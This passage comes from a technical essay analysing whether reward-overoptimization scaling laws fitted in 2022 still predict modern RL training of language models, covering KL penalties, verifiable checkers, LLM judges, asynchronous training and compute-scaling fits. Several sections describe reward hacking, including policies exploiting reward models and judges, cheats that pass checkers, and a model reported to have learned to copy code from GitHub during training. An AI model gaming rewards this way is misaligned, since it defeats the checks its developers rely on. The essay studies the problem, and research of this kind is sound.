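where π_old is the policy that generated the batch and τ is the strength of the restraint. The log-ratio therefore measures distance from a recent policy, not from the initial one. If training reached the optimum on every batch, the effect would be roughly that of resetting the reference after every batch. After 1,000 batches, the restraint would be equivalent to a penalty towards the initial policy with λ = τ/1,000. It slows the policy down but hardly limits how far it can go.

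*LEGO-RL* does use a penalty with a reference policy, but the penalty is very weak. If half the attempts at a task pass and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so λ = 0.001 is equivalent to 0.0005 in reward units. If the penalty behaves like an ordinary KL penalty, raising the success rate by one percentage point offsets 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference policy.

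A missing reference penalty is therefore no reason by itself to reject the 2022 fits. Looser clipping is a better reason, because Gao and colleagues suspected that PPO's implicit restraint reduced overoptimization, and later recipes allow much larger changes per token. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) uses clipping parameters of 0.28 to 0.40 to speed up convergence, while the 2022 runs used 0.2.

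Response length also changes the meaning of the horizontal axis, because KL adds up over tokens. The 2022 runs sampled sequences of 256 tokens, while the average length in *Olmo 3* was 14,628. With the same average KL per token, the longer responses have 57 times the total KL and 7.6 times the distance d. A peak at 403 nats, as in the earlier invented example, corresponds to 1.6 nats per token in a 256-token response but only 0.03 in a response of 14,628 tokens. Nobody has shown that α and β stay the same when responses are this much longer.

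### When a checker supplies the reward

The source of the reward probably affects the curve more than any of these optimizer settings. In theory, the path depends on the proxy but not on the recipe. *DAPO* replaces the reward model with a rule that gives +1 if the final answer matches the known answer and −1 otherwise, because policies tend to exploit learned reward models.

Proxy reward then has a ceiling. Suppose the initial policy passes the check on a prompt with probability p. The nearest policy that always passes keeps the passing responses in their original proportions and drops the rest, which takes

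KL = log(1/p).

The minimum KL needed to always pass a prompt is 2.3 nats if the initial policy passes 10% of the time and 6.9 nats if it passes once in a thousand tries. Further KL can't raise proxy reward on that prompt. In the 2022 experiments, by contrast, proxy reward kept growing roughly in proportion to d.

The usual explanation for falling gold reward also changes. Suppose a checker passes every honest solution and some cheats, and the initial policy's responses include 1% honest solutions and 0.1% cheats that pass. The theoretical optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor because both earn the same reward. When λ is close to zero, 91% of responses are honest solutions and 9% are cheats. If the initial policy instead produced 0.1% honest solutions and 1% cheats, the final shares would be reversed, but honest solutions would still have risen from 0.1% to 9%.

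With such a checker, the rate of honest solutions therefore never falls along the theoretical path. It can fall only if training leaves that path, for example because a cheat learned on one task spreads to tasks the policy used to solve honestly. Whether that happens depends on the training recipe, so a β fitted with PPO against a learned reward model is of little use for predicting it.

Cheating does occur in large runs. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* describes how the model learned during training to download code from GitHub. Z.ai added a rule-based filter and a language-model judge, which fixed that exploit but also replaced the proxy. If a developer makes such a change partway through a run, the points before and after it don't belong on one curve.

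### Judges and mixed rewards

Many tasks have no exact check, so developers use language models as judges, which is closer to the 2022 setting. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores without reasoning first, and measured gold reward with a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. At every λ tested (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1), the policy exploited the training judge in a similar way. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers found no measurable benefit from the penalty under the gold judge. So overoptimization isn't limited to reward models trained on comparisons, though the experiment gives no α or β for a judge.

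Large runs often combine several sources of reward. For general tasks, GLM-5's training uses rules, reward models that output scores, and language-model judges that write evaluations. Z.ai considers the reward models easier to exploit and the judges noisier. Kimi K2 acts as its own critic, comparing its responses against written criteria, and Moonshot keeps updating the critic on tasks with checkable answers, so the proxy changes along with the policy. These updates might correct the proxy's errors before the policy can exploit them, which would lower β, but the fitted formula assumes a fixed proxy.

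An average over mixed tasks can also hide a decline. Suppose half the prompts use a reward model whose gold reward curve has the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.5, and the other half use a checker. Between d = 2.7 and d = 5, gold reward on the first half falls from 1.36 to 0.98. If gold reward on the second half rises from 0.5 to 1.0, the average still rises from 0.93 to 0.99.

The GLM-4.5 report compares the training reward with an outside measure, which is rare. Z.ai trained the model to follow instructions with rewards from rules, a reward model and a critique model, and tracked its score on SysBench, a separate test. The reward and the score rose together for about 1,000 steps, with no clear sign of reward hacking. This is encouraging for mixed rewards, but the results are plotted against steps rather than KL, so they don't show whether the policy passed the KL at which a single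 reward model would have failed.

### Samples from several versions of the policy

Asynchronous training is useful because long responses take very different amounts of time to generate. *Olmo 3* used 20 nodes to generate responses for its 32-billion-parameter model and eight to train it. Waiting for the longest response in every batch would have wasted up to 54% of the computing power.

These samples may be fewer updates old than those in 2022, when PPO probably made at least 128 updates per batch. Age alone might not change the curve much, since Noukhovitch and colleagues found that PPO runs with very different sample ages followed roughly the same curve. But in their experiments, a single version of the policy generated each response. In asynchronous training of agents, the weights can change several times while the model is working on a task, so different parts of one response come from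 different versions of the policy.

This makes PPO's correction hard to compute exactly. Hou and colleagues use the probability recorded when the model generated each token, and ignore the token if its probability has since changed too much. For mathematics, they keep tokens whose current probability is between 0.7 and 6.0 times the recorded one, and for coding, between 0.2 and 4.0 times. If a token has become seven times as likely and has a negative advantage, PPO still lowers its probability, while SAO ignores it. Skipping such tokens avoids unstable updates, but it could also preserve some bad behaviors that PPO would correct.

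The test runs used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. GRPO with the new masking rule stayed stable and performed about as well as SAO until roughly step 400, when SAO pulled ahead. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, GRPO with masking finished at 27.0% and SAO at 29.8%. A comparison that ended at step 400 would not have shown this difference.

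Removing the KL penalty may also make stale samples more harmful. Shah and colleagues found that a penalty stabilized training on number puzzles, and they saw the same effect when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Large runs that drop the penalty need another source of stability, such as the masking in SAO or the limit on sample age that Z.ai set for GLM-5.

*Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* makes several updates on each fixed batch, so the later updates use old data even when samples arrive without delay. In experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues, reusing batches raised the KL needed to reach a given win rate, so batch reuse is more likely to change the curve than a delay in delivering samples.

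### Recipes that change during training

The 2022 formula describes a run with a fixed recipe, but developers often change the recipe during a large run. ByteDance increased the maximum response length and the number of responses per prompt while training *Seed-Coder*. Z.ai switched GLM-4.5 to much harder problems in a second stage, using only those that the model failed to solve in eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. A harder set of prompts has a different curve, so gold reward can drop at the switch even if the policy hasn't become worse.

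Sampling temperature can also change during training. Moonshot lowered it for Kimi K2, while Z.ai raised it for GLM-4.5 whenever reward levelled off. Temperature affects the measured KL even if the weights don't change. At a temperature of 1, the earlier 90/10 policy has a KL of 0.37 nats from the 50/50 policy. At a temperature of 0.6, the same weights give the first response 97.5% of the time, which raises the KL to 0.58 nats.

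Some developers even replace the model that reinforcement learning starts from. For agent tasks, Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 with reinforcement learning, used the result to generate new supervised training data, and began reinforcement learning again from a model trained on that data. Z.ai trained GLM-5 in separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general tasks, then in a final stage trained it to imitate earlier checkpoints to recover lost skills. In runs like these, the distance from the first model, the distance from the start of the current stage and the total distance moved during training are different quantities. The 2022 experiments can't be used to determine which of them predicts gold reward.

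### Limits of public disclosure

To place a run on a fitted curve, outsiders need its KL divergence from the initial policy and its gold reward at several points. Developers seldom publish either. *Leum-VL Technical Report* does report a KL divergence, which stayed below 0.3 over 150 steps without a KL penalty, but the run's position on the curve depends on whether that figure is per response or per token. If it is the total for a response, d was below 0.55, close to the origin, where the 2022 formula probably fails. If it is an average per token, as training software often reports, a 500-token response could be as much as 150 nats from the initial policy, which would make d about 12.

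The published description of a method can also omit the settings used in the large run. Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters, but the batch size and clipping limits above come from the 30-billion-parameter test model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the methods specific to GLM-5.2 as undisclosed. It also reports that GLM-5.2 showed more reward hacking than GLM-5.1. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai applied the same recipe to a larger and more varied set of tasks for the next model. SiliconANGLE adds that AI agents built the training environments and automated pipelines generated reward signals, so an outsider who knew the algorithm would still not know what the proxy was.

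It would take a systematic check of system cards and technical papers to find out how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published about the reinforcement learning settings of their current models. Even if a company published its algorithm, λ, clipping limits, batch size and learning rate, outsiders couldn't place the run relative to a fitted curve without measurements of KL and gold reward from that run.

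## Do fits of performance against compute carry over from one recipe to another?

The closest large-scale evidence comes from experiments that varied the recipe on problems with checkable answers and plotted success rate against compute. These experiments test whether a formula fitted to a short run predicts a longer one, and which settings change its coefficients. They don't measure a gap between proxy and gold reward, because the same kind of checker supplies both the training reward and the final score.

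### A sigmoid with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Every 100 updates, they sampled 16 answers to each of 1,000 held-out problems and recorded the pass rate R. They fitted

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where C is the compute used so far and R₀ the initial pass rate. A is the ceiling that R approaches with unlimited compute. The run has made half of its total gain at C_mid, and a larger B makes the rise steeper.

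Their fits for two batch sizes show how the coefficients interact. With a batch size of 768, A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 GPU-hours. With 2,048, A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. Suppose that R₀ = 0.3. After 4,000 GPU-hours, (C_mid/C)^B for the smaller batch is 0.636^1.92 = 0.42. The run has therefore made 1/1.42, or 70%, of its possible gain of 0.31, and its pass rate is 0.52. The same calculation gives the other entries:

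| GPU-hours | Batch size 768 | Batch size 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The larger batch overtakes the smaller one only after about 38,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared the raw pass rates at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the wrong recipe for a long run.

Khatri and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the run with the larger batch, and it closely matched the results up to 100,000. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the run up to 45,000. A power law did much worse on the 8-billion-parameter run. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, while the sigmoid, fitted to the same data, predicted 0.645, and the run levelled off near 0.65.

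Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times and got values of A that differed by at most 0.015, so they treat differences under 0.02 as noise. The 2022 proxy–gold fits have no such error margin. Each of Khatri and colleagues' forecasts extends a run under the same recipe. They fitted A, B and C_mid separately for each recipe and didn't try to predict one recipe's coefficients from another's.

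### Which choices moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues started from a recipe close to GRPO, with no KL penalty, and changed one part at a time. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, which they also varied. The table shows some of the results.

| Change | Starting recipe | Ceiling A | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit precision in the model's final layer | Baseline | 0.52 to 0.61 | — |
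| DAPO's clipped loss replaced by GSPO or CISPO | Baseline | Much higher | — |
| Alternating generation and training replaced by continuous generation | Baseline | Similar | Much higher |
| Different ways of normalizing advantages | Baseline | Similar | Similar |
| Batch size raised from 768 to 2,048 | ScaleRL | 0.610 to 0.645 | Lower |
| Response limit raised from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens | ScaleRL | 0.610 to 0.645 | Lower |

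The precision change matters because the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them compute slightly different token probabilities, which distorts the ratio between the two policies. CISPO caps this ratio but keeps every token in the update, whereas PPO's clip can remove some. Loosening DAPO's upper clipping limit also raised the ceiling at first, then lowered it.

The third row compares two ways of training on stale samples. In one, the policy generates a large batch, then is updated up to eight times on parts of it before generating more. In the other, generation never stops, and the generating machines receive new weights even in the middle of a response. The ceilings were similar, but continuous generation reached its ceiling with less compute because fewer machines sat idle. This resembles the small PPO experiments in which stale samples slowed training without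 changing the curve. However, the paper is inconsistent about the ceiling, because an appendix describes this choice as one of the few that affect it.

When the researchers started from ScaleRL and reversed one choice at a time, most of the differences in A disappeared. Each run used 16,000 GPU-hours, and the values of A all agreed to within the 0.02 margin. Returning to DAPO's loss now left A about the same and reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77. Returning to lower precision also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still hurt the mixture-of-experts model.

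One explanation is that the settings interact. Higher precision may help a great deal only when the loss is sensitive to errors in the ratio. Another is that the first round of experiments overstated the differences in A. Many of those runs lasted only 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and the fits left out the first 1,500, which left a short stretch of the curve for estimating the ceiling. Under either explanation, a correction measured on one recipe can't simply be added to another.

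B and C_mid mostly describe how fast the policy moves along a proxy–gold curve, but they also depend on the hardware, since idle machines use GPU-hours without moving the policy. The ceiling, A, is harder to classify because a recipe might have a higher one either by getting more success from each nat of KL or by continuing along the same curve after another recipe has stalled. Plotting pass rate against KL would distinguish these two cases.

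The good forecasts also apply only to stable runs. The sigmoid could not have predicted that the baseline would become unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its responses were hitting the length limit.

### Sigmoid or straight line

A simpler law has no ceiling:

R = R₀ + k log(C/C_ref).

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with the log-linear law, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount, k log 2, to the score. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

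Within the fitted range, the two laws fit about equally well. Across the five benchmarks and two training sets, the shares of variation they explained never differed by more than 4 percentage points. When the runs continued past that range, the one trained only on mathematics followed the log-linear law more closely, while the one with added programming problems levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Adding about a tenth more training data therefore changed which law extrapolated better. It also changed the coefficients. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the fitted gain per doubling of compute rose from 3.9 to 6.6 points.

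Extrapolation was reliable on mathematics tests and the average score, but less reliable on programming and planning. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to held-out problems from the training set, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues also used tests of skills that the training didn't directly reward. A good fit in the training domain is therefore weak evidence that curves will fit well in other domains.

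Doubling the compute is also a weak test. Near its midpoint, the sigmoid is close to a straight line in log C with slope B(A − R₀)/4. For the larger-batch run above, both give a pass rate of 0.47 at the midpoint. At twice that compute, the straight line predicts 0.57 and the sigmoid 0.56. At 100,000 GPU-hours, about nine times the midpoint, the line predicts 0.80 and the sigmoid 0.64.

Early data can't determine the ceiling either. When C is far below C_mid, the sigmoid reduces to

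R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B.

The data then determine (A − R₀)/C_mid^B but not A, much as a short proxy–gold run can't separate α from β. For the mathematics-only run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the fit put the ceiling at 100% and the midpoint above a million GPU-hours, although the model had scored only 35% at step 200. For the other run on the same test, the fitted ceiling was 49% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38% with compute measured in steps.

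An estimate of the ceiling can be stable and still be inaccurate. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports that the estimated ceiling of a self-play method had a standard deviation of only 1.1% across 100 fits. It also warns against reading much into differences of that size and notes that the true ceiling can't be known.

### A collapse law with two settings as inputs

In the laws above, a new recipe means new coefficients. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, instead put two settings into the law itself: the learning rate η, and the number of updates S between deliveries of new weights to the machines that generate responses. A larger S means older samples. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics and recorded when the training reward suddenly dropped. Both models gave the same results:

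| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Collapse at update 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | Stable | Stable | 320 |

Two rules summarize the table. A run collapses if Sη is at least 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ and stays stable if Sη is at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. If it collapses, it does so after t updates, where

tη = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Halving the learning rate can make a run stable or just double the time before it fails. Some unstable runs improved on both training and validation problems before they collapsed, so early gains did not mean a run was stable.

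Song and colleagues explain the rules by how far the policy moves. Between deliveries of new weights, the parameters can move up to roughly Sη, which limits the error from stale samples. If this error keeps pushing the policy in one direction, the Adam optimizer's normalized steps move it by about η per update, so it leaves the region where the updates are reliable when tη reaches a fixed value. The derivation assumes that the direction persists, which the experiments didn't test directly.

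The agreement in the table is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues could detect a collapse only when the generating machines received new weights. At S = 32 and η = 10⁻⁶, the collapse could have happened at any point in the first 32 updates. Given this uncertainty in timing, the constant could be from 2.9 to 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

Two sets of runs were used to check the law outside the fit. Repeating the four S = 32 runs of the 3-billion-parameter model with two new seeds gave identical collapse times. Four further runs, with learning rates of 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁸, remained stable for about 1,400 updates, more than twice the collapse time the formula would give. But three of the four had values of Sη between 1.6 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, a range where the law made no prediction, so these runs did more to narrow down the boundary than to test it.

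In a harder test, on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and different training data, only the form of the law carried over. Collapse times, measured only at S = 16, were again inversely proportional to the learning rate, but the constant was 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. At η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, the Llama constant would have predicted a collapse at update 160, but the collapse came at update 320.

Other recipes depart much further from Song and colleagues' fit. Cheng, Huang and colleagues made four updates per batch at η = 10⁻⁶. If S = 4 describes this setup, Sη is 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the collapse boundary, and the Llama constant predicts failure after 32 updates. Their runs continued for 350 steps, or about 1,400 updates, while mathematics scores rose. Khatri and colleagues trained a GRPO recipe with eight updates per batch. At their standard learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, the Llama constant predicts collapse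 after 64 updates, but they report instability only after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which is thousands of updates. These runs differed from Song and colleagues' in model, data, batch size and KL penalty, which were all held fixed within each model family in the original fit, and any of these differences could have changed the constant.

### Adding settings to a proxy–gold curve

A proxy–gold curve could take recipe settings as inputs in the same way. The 2022 fits already did this for the size of the reward model, and Aouad and colleagues did something similar for the number of comparisons. For learning rate η and batch size N, one could try

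β = β₀ (η/η₀)^u (N/N₀)^v,

with a similar expression for α. Researchers would estimate u and v from small runs, then predict the whole curve for a combination they hadn't tried.

Earlier work has fitted power laws to these settings, but they predict the best setting for a given amount of compute, not the coefficients of a curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on two video games with A2C, an older algorithm that uses a critic. The best batch size grew with compute, C, as C^0.39 in one game and C^0.26 in the other, so ten times the compute called for a batch 2.5 or 1.8 times as large. The best learning rate barely changed. At ten times the compute used for the fit, the predicted settings scored 32.0 and 63.5, close to the best scores from a full search, 32.3 and 64.8. Zheng and colleagues argue, though, that such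 laws needn't exist for every environment.

In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) divided sampling compute for language models into problems per batch, responses per problem and number of updates. The best number of responses per problem rose with compute and then levelled off. This pattern held for three base models and several sets of problems, but the number at which it levelled off depended on the model and the data. The researchers first had to stabilize training. They used different recipes for easy and hard problems because a KL penalty and an entropy bonus helped on easy problems but destabilized training on hard ones.

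The fit may also need the starting model as an input. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pretraining loss score higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that models pretrained on more tokens improve faster.

Fitting a law with all these inputs would take many runs, since three values of each of five settings make 243 combinations. Changing one setting at a time takes only 11 runs, but it can't detect interactions such as those in the ScaleRL experiments. Combining settings into fewer variables would reduce the number of runs. Song and colleagues needed only the product Sη to separate stable from unstable runs, and under the noise model described earlier, learning rate and batch size might affect α mainly through η/N, or η/√N with Adam.

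The coefficients would also have to be precise. An error of 0.02 in a ceiling of 0.61, about 3%, barely affects the forecast, but a 3% error in β would move the hypothetical gold peak from 403 nats to about 320.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, come closest to having the data needed to test whether fits carry over between recipes. They trained Qwen3 policies to write stories with online DPO, using language-model judges to choose between pairs of responses. They varied the judge's size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the policy's size from 0.6 to 8 billion, and the DPO coefficient λ from 0.002 to 0.1. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings. But they mostly changed one setting at a time. They present their fitted curves as descriptions of these runs, and nobody has used the curves to predict the results of a new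 recipe.

### A success rate has no peak to predict

The sigmoid can't describe the fall in gold reward under overoptimization, because with A above R₀ it only rises. Suppose a developer measures the invented proxy–gold curve with α = 1 and β = 0.5 at d = 1 and d = 2, where gold reward is 1.00 and 1.31. A straight line in log d through those points predicts 1.71 at d = 5, but the true value is 0.98, lower than at d = 1. A sigmoid could level off, unlike the line, but it couldn't predict the decline.

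The consequences of a wrong forecast also differ. A developer who overestimates the ceiling of a success rate wastes compute on extra training but still has a model about as good as before, whereas one who predicts that gold reward will peak later than it does makes the model worse by training past the peak.

In one comparison, Raychev and colleagues used two judges with 4 billion parameters to train policies of the same size. Both judges reasoned before choosing, but only one had been trained to predict the gold judge's preferences. With that judge, the policy's gold rating peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. With the other judge, the rating was 542 at that step, so the ranking of the two recipes depended on when training stopped. A law for the ceiling would have predicted neither the peak nor the reversal.

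When a checker supplies the reward, performance can also decline outside the measured task. In the mathematics-only run by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 14% to 33% over 200 steps, while the score on a test of software tool use fell from 31% to 23%. Khatri and colleagues saw a milder version with small batches. The pass rate on held-out problems kept rising after scores on separate benchmarks had stalled, so their fitted curve continued to predict progress that no longer appeared on those benchmarks.
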